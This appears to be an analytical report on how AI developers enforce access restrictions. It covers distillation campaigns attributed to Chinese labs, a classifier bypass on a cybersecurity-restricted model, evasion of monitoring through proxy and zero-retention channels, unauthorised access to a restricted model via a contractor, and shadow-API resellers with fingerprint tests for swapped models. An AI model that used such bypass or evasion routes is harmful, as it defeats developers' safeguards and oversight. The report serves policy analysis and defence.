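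According to the national-security publication Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had been victims of similar attacks, and Google cited one of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies, including all three from Anthropic's disclosure, and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of their activity.

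The agencies may have their own intelligence, which would make their statement independent corroboration, or they may be relying partly on Anthropic, which shares its findings with the authorities. A reader can't tell which, because their account of DeepSeek and Moonshot lists the American models and skills that each lab copied but doesn't include the records behind the list.

Some details conflict with other public information. NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. They also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5. In its report from the same month, Anthropic counts a single distillation case involving Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by another lab, Zhipu, which gave up. The first discrepancy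 may just be careless dating. The second matters more because, if the agencies are right, Anthropic either missed a campaign against its best public model or left it out of its report.

### Alibaba and the campaigns that followed

In June 2026, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. It attributed over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

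*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian argued that distillation is a common industry technique and that Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba was meant to hold back China's progress. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and the lack of permission, which Tian's argument doesn't address. Alibaba had not replied to Global Times when the article was published.

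By September Anthropic was accusing seven labs. Its figures cover different periods, so they don't allow a ranking.

| Lab | Disclosed in February 2026 | Disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
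| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran a resale service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts of other people's exchanges |

The June letter implies that Alibaba had about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the September report implies at least 1.6 million. Either Alibaba increased its use, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed in June. Anthropic knew about the campaign by June, but Alibaba was still getting answers in July. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

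The newer campaigns are probably also harder to recognise from their content. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. Because these requests came from real customers, they would have lacked the repetitive structure that Anthropic had described in February. SenseTime's purchases of transcripts are even harder to detect, because a lab that buys a transcript doesn't have to send Claude a request.

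In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". Reasoning tokens are the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They are especially valuable for training, but a lab that can't get them may still collect the final answers. Even a 90 per cent cut could leave a lot of data. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three labs in February.

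Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, published on the Chinese news site DoNews. If the rate is a share of accounts, fewer than one honest customer in a thousand is affected, but if it is a share of requests, a customer who sends a thousand requests a day could be wrongly blocked almost daily.

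Banning a user is about the heaviest penalty a developer can impose by itself, which is why Anthropic took the Alibaba case to Congress. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, as saying that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". His view is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 two weeks earlier, which treated remote access as an export. Lawfare doubted that anything short of an outright ban would stop the trade in access, because it is so lucrative. It considered action against specific companies a more promising deterrent, but one that would be complicated by the wider trade relationship between the US and China.

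### What the 99 per cent figure for Fable 5 measures

Besides restricting who may use Claude, as in its campaign against distillation, Anthropic uses classifiers on Fable 5 to enforce limits on cybersecurity uses. The suspension of June 2026 led it to publish a success rate for one of these classifiers. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including two from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

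The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since its own department had just imposed the export controls. But the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or the share that succeeded, and the praise extends to the old safeguards, which the Amazon researchers had bypassed. The two findings are compatible because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a specific weakness, about which a general verdict reveals little.

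The 99 per cent figure has the opposite limitation, since it describes only one technique. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 harmful attempts on a model, and that 100 of them use a technique the developer knows about. The classifier stops 99 of those. If it stops 80 per cent of the other 900, it misses 180 of them, so 181 of the 1,000 attempts get through, or about 18 per cent. If it stops 99.9 per cent of the other 900, only about 0.2 per cent of all attempts get through. The developer could truthfully publish the same 99 per cent figure in both cases. The figure also becomes less informative over time, because attackers who learn that a technique no longer works will try something else.

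Some misuse moves to other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, but switched to Opus 4.6 and another developer's model after Fable's safeguards spoiled its results, because it judged their safeguards weaker. A researcher working on bird flu from an unsupported region used two of Anthropic's weaker models for a similar reason. Anthropic counts this as a success, since weaker models give less help. That seems right for the bird flu case, where Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. The Zhipu case is less reassuring, because Zhipu still got useful data from the other developer's model.

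A percentage also gives every failure the same weight. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a severity scale for bypasses with four criteria: how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would probably score low on added capability. A bypass that unlocked every kind of attack would be far more serious, even if it worked only one time in a hundred. At the end of June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found such a bypass for Fable 5.

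### Monitoring and customers' privacy

Reviewing patterns requires stored records, which some customers' contracts rule out. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep prompts and answers after delivering the response. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on this. A classifier can still screen the text as it passes, but nobody can review it later.

A case from May 2026 shows how zero-retention services can hide prohibited use. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about modifying the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Claude isn't available and used a zero-retention service to hide their requests. Anthropic banned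 the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention terms. The platform's developers had also used Claude outside the zero-retention channel to help build it, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about the platform. If they had been more careful, Anthropic might have learned little beyond the blocked request.

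Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires at least the basic visibility that stored data provides. The case supports this, although stored records can also expose a lot of innocent work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Monitoring can also reach people who never chose to use Claude. The customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded thought they were using a Chinese model and had no chance to accept or refuse Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's investigators found their material, including an analysis of surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. Moonshot and DeepSeek caused the exposure, but Anthropic also described some of the material in a public report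 and argued that what AI companies learn from monitoring could support policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. A foreign company deciding whether to trust an American model with its secrets could reasonably see that as a warning.

A developer could limit the intrusion by deleting the text and keeping only the metadata. Much of the evidence in the February disclosure was metadata, so investigators could probably still find networks of fraudulent accounts. They would be much less likely to find a dangerous research project on an account that otherwise looked normal. Metadata can still be intrusive, since it was enough for Anthropic to identify individual DeepSeek researchers.

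### Sharing warnings between developers

A lab that spreads its requests over several American developers may look unimportant to each of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies do this deliberately, and they urge model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. Anthropic already gives technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. According to *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026), the US government has also promised to share intelligence with American companies.

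The indicators can reveal much less about customers than the customers' prompts would. A network address or payment pattern may be enough for another company to find the same accounts on its own service. But a customer whom one developer wrongly suspects could lose access to several models at once. The indicators may also lead a company to blame the wrong lab. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the labs used the same proxy services. A company that received those account details as a warning about Alibaba might correctly block the traffic but misidentify who sent it.

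## Cloud platforms, integrators and contractors

Cloud platforms, integrators and contractors put many customers behind one account, as proxy services do, but with the developer's permission. They agree to respect the developer's restrictions and must then apply them to people the developer has never dealt with and usually can't name.

### How the cloud platforms divide the work

The table shows who does what when a business uses Claude Fable 5 through each of the three big platforms, according to their terms and documentation in 2026.

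| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the customer | AWS, from an email address, a means of payment and a form | Google, from the account and the customer's description of itself | Microsoft, through its sign-in and billing systems |
| Who reviews stored traffic | AWS | Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who holds the logs | AWS | Google, which shares the data with Anthropic | Anthropic |
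| Who can cut off access | AWS or Anthropic | Google or Anthropic | Microsoft or Anthropic |

Bedrock does little to identify customers. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, Anthropic requires new customers to complete a form giving their name, website, industry and intended use, and stating whether their users will be internal, external or both. A student can link to a personal portfolio instead of a company website. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, before anyone can check the answers. One form can cover every account in an organisation, and AWS doesn't require it on one of its technical routes to the models. Access depends on the answers only in GovCloud, AWS's separate service for government work.

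Google involved Anthropic more when Claude 3 was new. It passed customers' request forms to Anthropic, which decided whether to approve them, according to a forum reply in *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*. Today, someone at the customer's organisation has to accept a safety addendum once per project and confirm that they have authority to bind the organisation. This gives Google a company to hold responsible, but no information about that company's users.

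The contracts permit more monitoring than the platforms say they carry out. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let Anthropic keep and review customers' prompts to its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, and the models' answers, even if the customers use a cloud platform. But AWS says that it reviews the retained text itself and shares none of it with model providers. Similarly, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* lets Google keep the text for up to 60 days, but its documentation gives a limit of 30. A regulator who read only the contracts would probably overestimate how much Anthropic sees on AWS's Bedrock platform.

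Even AWS and Anthropic have given different accounts of where customer data goes. In June, AWS warned customers of Fable 5 that their data would leave AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic stated on its support page that data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* suggested that both statements could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the text where AWS stored it. It also criticized both companies for not giving a clear answer in writing.

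A customer that says it uses "Claude on AWS" could mean either Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. The second product appears on the same AWS bill, but under the AWS service terms Anthropic processes the text outside AWS, in a location Anthropic chooses. An investigator would have to know which product the customer used before deciding whom to ask for the logs.

The Microsoft arrangement gives Anthropic the best view of what people ask, and some customers avoid it for that reason. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's staff could review flagged content even when customers chose to host the model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had refused to use Claude through Foundry because of how it handled data.

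Large customers can often negotiate lighter monitoring. Google Cloud by default exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging for most of its own models. Microsoft lets customers with a dedicated account team apply to modify abuse monitoring on the models it sells directly. Both companies know their largest customers well, which is a reason to trust those customers. But some large customers are integrators with many users of their own, and a platform can know an integrator well while knowing little about its users.

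Anthropic is now developing a version of this bargain for Fable 5. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) describes a system in which the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the logs for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. This should work well when a thief has stolen the customer's password or an employee is breaking the rules, because the customer wants to stop them too. It is much weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, since the people who receive the warning may be the ones who caused it. Anthropic still runs its real-time filters on all traffic.

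All three platforms can at least switch a model off. During the June suspension, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic therefore depended on AWS to carry out the order on Bedrock.

### What integrators have to find out about their users

On Bedrock, Anthropic is legally the seller, although AWS sends the bill. The contract, dated August 2025 and reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, lets customers build Claude into products for their own users. The integrator is then responsible for everything that happens under its account. Both the integrator and its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy and list of supported regions.

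An older version of Anthropic's terms asked integrators only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users complied. The current wording is stricter, but those users have usually signed no agreement with Anthropic and may never have seen its list of supported regions.

The contract's trust and safety clauses oblige the integrator to help Anthropic verify the integrator's own identity and use of the service, but don't require it to verify who its users are, check where they live or keep records of what they ask. An integrator that lets people sign up with only an email address would be in breach if one of its users was in a barred region, but it could easily never find out. The AWS security blog only suggests that companies building on Bedrock add their own systems to detect problematic users.

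Some integrators can offer their customers zero data retention, which may leave no stored text for an investigator to examine later. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that certain products built on Claude may pass this option on to eligible business customers for a limited time, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

### How contracts carry a restriction down the chain

A contract generally binds only the parties to it. If Anthropic sells to a platform, the platform to an integrator and the integrator to a manufacturer, Anthropic's restrictions bind the manufacturer only if the manufacturer's own contract includes them. Lawyers use a flow-down clause to require each buyer to impose the same duties on the next.

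Google's addendum for resellers of advanced AI models covers customers who haven't accepted Google's own terms. The reseller's contract with them must impose equivalent duties and let Google enforce those duties directly, even though Google is not a party to the contract. Otherwise, Google could only complain to the reseller, which might be slow to act against a customer that pays it well. In July 2026, Google Cloud clarified how its partner terms deal with potential abuse by such customers.

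Google's clause is good evidence of how such a clause can be designed, but its reach is limited. It applies only to resellers that Google has appointed, not to ordinary integrators. It also doesn't specify whether a reseller's customer that resells the model must pass on the same terms. "Equivalent" duties may well include passing them on, but a company two contracts further down could argue otherwise. Google can also enforce a right only against customers it knows exist.

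Timing can weaken a flow-down clause too. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms for orders placed through the reseller Carahsoft, the customer receives the service-specific terms attached to its order, as they stood when the order began. Customers with long-running orders could therefore have agreed to older versions than newer customers. But those terms define supported regions as the ones Anthropic currently supports, so a change to the list should reach existing customers as well.

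A right to ask questions is much weaker than a right to audit. Suppose Anthropic asks an integrator whether anyone in a barred region uses its product. If the integrator never records where its users are, it can truthfully reply that it knows of no one, even if some people there do use it. With an audit right, an examiner could pick 200 user accounts at random and compare their sign-up details, payment records and login locations. Anthropic's trust and safety clauses on Bedrock provide for requests for information but not for this kind of inspection. Auditing thousands of small integrators would be expensive, so a developer would probably have to audit only a sample of them.

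Integrators must promptly tell Anthropic if they believe somebody has compromised their account. The clause doesn't define "promptly" in hours or days, and it doesn't cover an ordinary user who breaks the rules without compromising the account. Integrators can only report incidents they notice, so those with poor monitoring have less to report than careful ones. A developer that treated reports as a bad sign would therefore penalize the more careful integrators.

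Anthropic's strongest remedy is to suspend an integrator, which it may do if it reasonably believes that even one of the integrator's users is breaking the usage policy. If the integrator's tool has 5,000 users, suspension would cut off 4,999 other people to stop one. The integrator might do better to close that user's account itself, but it can only do this if it can tell which user sent the request. Financial liability is a weaker threat for small companies. For most breaches, the contract caps what a customer owes at the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, so a company that paid $20,000 would owe at most $20,000. The cap doesn't apply when outsiders sue Anthropic over a prohibited use, but a small integrator may be unable to pay a large claim.

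### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Unlike integrators, contractors usually work for the developer instead of buying from it. AI companies commonly use them to test models, so a contractor may have access to a model that few customers can buy.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to the members of Project Glasswing. On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a small group in a private online chat had been using the model through a contractor's environment since the day it was announced.

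Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The company said it had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. Its statement didn't confirm who the users were, how long they had been using the model or what they had used it for.

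The rest of the account comes from Bloomberg, which got its information from the group. Bloomberg reported that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors was involved and that the group had used Mythos regularly out of curiosity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group had not used it for cyberattacks and, according to Bloomberg, still had access. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model that day. The claimed start date is harder to confirm, and the claim about motives rests entirely on the group's word.

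In April, Jungco reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the investigation was continuing and that the vendor involved and the full extent of the access were unknown.

If the group's dates are right, the restriction failed on its first day and stayed broken for at least two weeks. Anthropic's statement referred to a report, which suggests that the company learned of the access from journalists, although it may have had suspicions it didn't mention. Requests from inside a contractor's environment would presumably have looked like the contractor's own work, so Anthropic's finding of no wider access depends on how well its records separate the contractor's staff from everyone else using that environment.

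David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even if each of 3,000 people had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them would. Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model. The incident makes that plausible, because it shows that outsiders could get in, but it provides no evidence that a government did.

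A month later, the British defence think tank RUSI published a study of a closely related problem, how to give outside evaluators access to AI models safely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) had support from Google and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its seven categories of risk include stolen or misused credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. It recommends security principles that include giving outsiders only the access their task requires and setting an end date.

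Either measure could have helped with Mythos, depending on details that the April reports don't give. A least-access rule would have kept the model out of the contractor's environment if the contractor's work didn't require it. Otherwise, the rule would have allowed the access, and an end date would have helped only if it fell within the two weeks. To notice the group sooner, Anthropic or the contractor would have needed a list of the people entitled to use the model and a way to match each session to one of them.

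### The records needed to trace a request

Suppose a regulator wants to know who sent a request, and the sender was the engineer in the earlier example, who works for a manufacturer and uses a code-review tool that runs on Bedrock. AWS's filters flag the request, and an AWS reviewer finds it serious. AWS can identify the integrator's account, but only the integrator can connect the request to one of its users. If the manufacturer bought the tool for its staff, the user account may be identified only as "engineering-team-4", and only the manufacturer knows who was using it that afternoon.

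Each company in the chain knows its immediate neighbours, so each has to keep a record that connects one neighbour to the next.

| Link | Records it would need |
|---|---|
| Developer | Who has approval for restricted models, and through which platform and account |
| Cloud platform | The time and reference number of each request, the customer's account, the verified business behind it, and any flag |
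| Integrator | The platform's reference number matched to its own user account, and how it identified that user |
| User's employer | Which employee held the account at that time |
| Contractor | The named staff on each project, their start and end dates, and who opened each session |

Only one company needs to keep the text of the request, because the others can find the right entry from its time and reference number. This limits the intrusion considerably. The integrator's record would show that a certain user sent request 48,213 at 15:04, but would not include its text.

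The integrator's record is probably the hardest to get right, because requests don't always correspond one-to-one with what people type. A coding agent can send hundreds of requests after a single instruction, and the integrator has to attach the same user to all of them. If the tool combines several people's questions in one request, the record has to list each person.

The search stops at the first missing record. If AWS keeps its logs for 30 days but the integrator deletes its own after a week, a regulator who requests records on day ten will get no further than the integrator. If the developer, platform, integrator and employer each have an independent 90 per cent chance of still holding a usable record, the chance that all four do is only about 66 per cent. A common minimum retention period would therefore help more than a very long one at the cloud platform alone.

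An integrator could also attach a random-looking label to each user's requests. The platform could then see, for example, that user 7Q2 had sent all 40 suspicious requests, without learning the person's name, and could ask the integrator to block that user instead of suspending the whole product. The platform could also notice patterns in one user's requests that are hidden when thousands of users share an account. However, a dishonest integrator could give one person many labels, so somebody would have to check the labels against the integrator's user records from time to time.

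Even complete records identify only the account holder, who may have shared the password with a colleague or be secretly reselling access. If one of the companies is abroad, the regulator may have no power to demand its records.

### The burden on small integrators

For a small integrator, storing these records would cost almost nothing. If its product handles 10,000 requests a day and each entry takes up a kilobyte, ninety days of entries would come to less than one gigabyte. Keeping the full text as well would take more space. Customers who choose to hold their own logs under Anthropic's new system will have to pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

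Checking identities costs more. At Wybitul's estimate of under $2 per check, checking 5,000 users would cost less than $10,000. But many small products rely on free trials. If one in twenty people who sign up pays, the company would spend up to $40 on checks for each paying customer, which could be more than a cheap subscription earns in several months. The extra step would also deter some people from trying the product.

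Staff time is likely to be the largest cost. If the filters flagged one in a thousand of those 10,000 daily requests, and each took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take an hour and forty minutes a day. A bank can give the job to an existing compliance team, while a five-person company would probably have to take a programmer off the product. Even a simple inquiry can be risky for a firm this small, because AWS may suspend an account if nobody answers its email. Anthropic designed its new safeguards with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider globally important. Those companies' needs may be a poor guide to what a five-person firm can manage.

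Varying the duties with the model and its users would make more sense than exempting small integrators altogether, because anyone who wanted to avoid the checks could use an exempt integrator's product. Every integrator that offers a Covered Model to outsiders could keep a record linking requests to user accounts for as long as the platform keeps the text. Only those offering the riskiest abilities would have to verify their users' identities. The Bedrock form already records whether a customer's users are internal or external, so AWS could use the answers to decide which customers need the stricter terms, if it spot-checked them. An integrator that found even these duties too much could offer an older Claude model, which the rules for Covered Models don't affect.

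## Unauthorised resale and tests of which model is being sold

Integrators and appointed resellers have the developer's permission to pass on access. A shadow API is a service that sells access to a model, or claims to, without that permission and without disclosing where it sends customers' requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the service must also get around the developer's regional restrictions. Its definition excludes cloud platforms, routing services that publish their suppliers, and software that forwards requests under the customer's own key.

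### Why people buy from shadow APIs

Some customers of unauthorised resellers live where the developer doesn't sell, some have no foreign payment card, and some find the official price too high. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) reports prices 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones and describes the customers as professors, students, hobbyists and employees of technology companies. Okta, an identity-management company, reports the same range of discounts and adds that some customers also want anonymity.

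According to Qian, sellers can charge so little because they make money in three ways. They get access for less than the list price, for instance by using free trial credits or splitting flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Some secretly send requests to a cheaper model or overstate how much text they processed. They may also sell records of their customers' requests and the answers, which other companies can use to train models. Chinese developers told Qian that these records bring in the real profit, but nobody has verified how widely sellers trade them. Anthropic's accusation that SenseTime bought transcripts is consistent with this account.

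Few businesses run the whole resale chain. One group supplies accounts, another runs the service, and smaller resellers buy access from that service in bulk. When a developer shuts down one service, that service's suppliers and customers can therefore find another quickly.

Some sellers secretly substitute cheaper models, which makes a restriction harder to verify because a seller that advertises a barred model may not have it.

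### An audit of three services

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, looked for shadow APIs in the published code of academic papers. They began with papers accepted in 2024 at the AI conferences ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 that had public code, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs, collected any new ones from the code they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. They found 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

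Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three of the services, which they chose for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests for a particular model). The researchers sent the same questions to these endpoints and to the official ones.

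The largest drop was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through the official API but about 37 per cent through the shadow APIs. Qian cites this result as evidence that sellers swap models. However, when the researchers ran a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers, all three endpoints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have used the real model but switched off or shortened its reasoning to save money. If so, the largest drop in the study came from a degraded version of the advertised model rather than a different model.

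Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint test because their answers looked more like another model's than the advertised model's. Another three matched the advertised model, but the match was unusually weak.

This failure rate is a poor guide to how many sellers lacked real access. In seven of the 11 failures, the closest match was another model from the same developer. One service's GPT-5-mini, for example, most closely matched the more expensive GPT-5. Of the 18 endpoints that claimed to offer OpenAI or Google models, 15 matched a model from the claimed developer. A regulator who wants to know whether OpenAI's regional restrictions hold should count a mislabelled OpenAI model as a probable leak, even though the customer got the wrong model.

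The other four failures matched small models that anyone can download. Two were GPT-5 endpoints that appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. Yet they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, which is hard to believe of a model that small. The researchers suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the advertised model on standard tests. But when they ran another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same competition, it scored 3 per cent, against 14 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, the model it appeared to have replaced. It seems more likely that the fingerprint test was wrong about GPT-5 or the sellers were mixing several models.

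Researchers disagree about how often the fingerprint test makes such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tried their tool, LLMmap, on six endpoints they had set up themselves, and it wrongly failed honest ones 3 per cent of the time. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *KBF* that it failed 5 of 16 honest endpoints. At the first rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average. At the second, they would produce seven or eight, not far below the 11 that Zhang and colleagues found. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their comparison may understate LLMmap's accuracy.

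Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model is evidence, but not proof, that the seller swapped models, and that it doesn't show what the seller intended. They also note that their test results cover three services over a few months and may not apply to the other 14, and that a sufficiently good imitation could pass every test.

### How fingerprinting works

A fingerprint test needs questions that different models answer differently. Fang and colleagues use moderately obscure facts with numerical answers, on which one model keeps giving the same number while others often give a different one. Common facts don't work because most models know them, and the most obscure facts don't work because a model guesses, so its answer changes from one attempt to the next. The number doesn't have to be correct, because the test only checks whether the seller's endpoint gives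 the same answer as the real model.

Their test for Claude Opus 4.6 had four steps:

1. The auditor asked the official model to suggest questions, repeated each one under different instructions and settings, and kept the 681 to which the answer stayed the same.
2. The auditor put these questions to the official model again. It disagreed with its own earlier answers 4.3 per cent of the time. To allow for chance, the method takes the top of a 99 per cent confidence range, here roughly 6.4 per cent, as the highest error rate, *p*₀, that the real model could plausibly have.
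3. The auditor put the questions to the seller's endpoint, and counted how many of the *n* usable answers differed from the recorded ones. Call this number *k*.
4. The auditor calculated the probability that a model with error rate *p*₀ would give at least *k* different answers, which is P(X ≥ *k*) where X follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials. If this was below 5 per cent, the auditor concluded that the endpoint was different.

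With 681 usable answers, an endpoint fails at about 55 differences, or 8 per cent. Five platforms in the main comparison sold Opus 4.6, with difference rates of 4.3, 8.2, 9.0, 19.7 and 47.9 per cent. The test flagged all but the first, although 8.2 and 9.0 per cent were close to the threshold. Across all the models in that comparison, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints.

LLMmap sends a set of prepared queries, converts the answers into a point in a mathematical space, and finds the nearest point in a database of known models. This lets it name a likely substitute, which Fang and colleagues' test doesn't do. But some known model will always be nearest, even if the model behind the endpoint isn't in the database.

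Sellers often add their own instructions to a customer's request, so even an honest endpoint may answer differently from the official one. Fang and colleagues compared the methods under six such settings. Their own method raised no false alarms in 30 trials of honest endpoints and caught all 60 substitutions, while LLMmap raised 19 false alarms and missed 14 substitutions.

### Comparing all of an endpoint's output

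Another kind of test asks whether two endpoints produce the same range of answers, without trying to recognise a particular model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both endpoints and measure how similar pairs of answers are, by counting the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment. The test then calculates

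average similarity within the official answers + average similarity within the seller's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

The result should be close to zero if the same model wrote both sets, and it is larger if answers resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and count how often those groups differ at least as much.

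The test typically detected an altered model 77 per cent of the time, using 20 to 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the version Meta had released. A provider can cause such a difference simply by compressing the model to save money.

A more demanding version, the rank-based uniformity test, scores the endpoint's answers with a copy of the genuine model. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the auditor needs to see the probability this copy gives each possible next word. Outsiders can't run the test on a model whose weights are secret, but its developer could.

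These tests can give different results for the same endpoints. *AgentProv* (2026) compared three of them on nine third-party endpoints. The test from Gao and colleagues accepted one endpoint as genuine, the rank-based test accepted two, and *AgentProv*'s own test, which is based on which software tools a model chooses, accepted seven. Some of these endpoints added hidden instructions, which can change a model's wording without changing many of its decisions.

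A customer who wants exactly the official service should probably prefer a strict test. Such a test is much less useful for finding leaks, because it may reject a seller that runs the real model with a few extra instructions. In the trials by Fang and colleagues, the test from Gao and colleagues rejected 29 of 30 honest endpoints.

The most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, by comparing the resellers' accuracy with that of the official services on the same questions. It flagged seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, the difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues had found no link between a shadow API's price and its loss of accuracy.

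When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. The sellers may have changed what they served, or the test may be unstable near its threshold. The test is also poor at telling closely related models apart. In simulations where OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the requests meant for Astra, it detected the substitution only 4 per cent of the time. The sample left out sellers that required cryptocurrency or had no English website, so the results are probably a poor guide to the services that people in barred countries use most.

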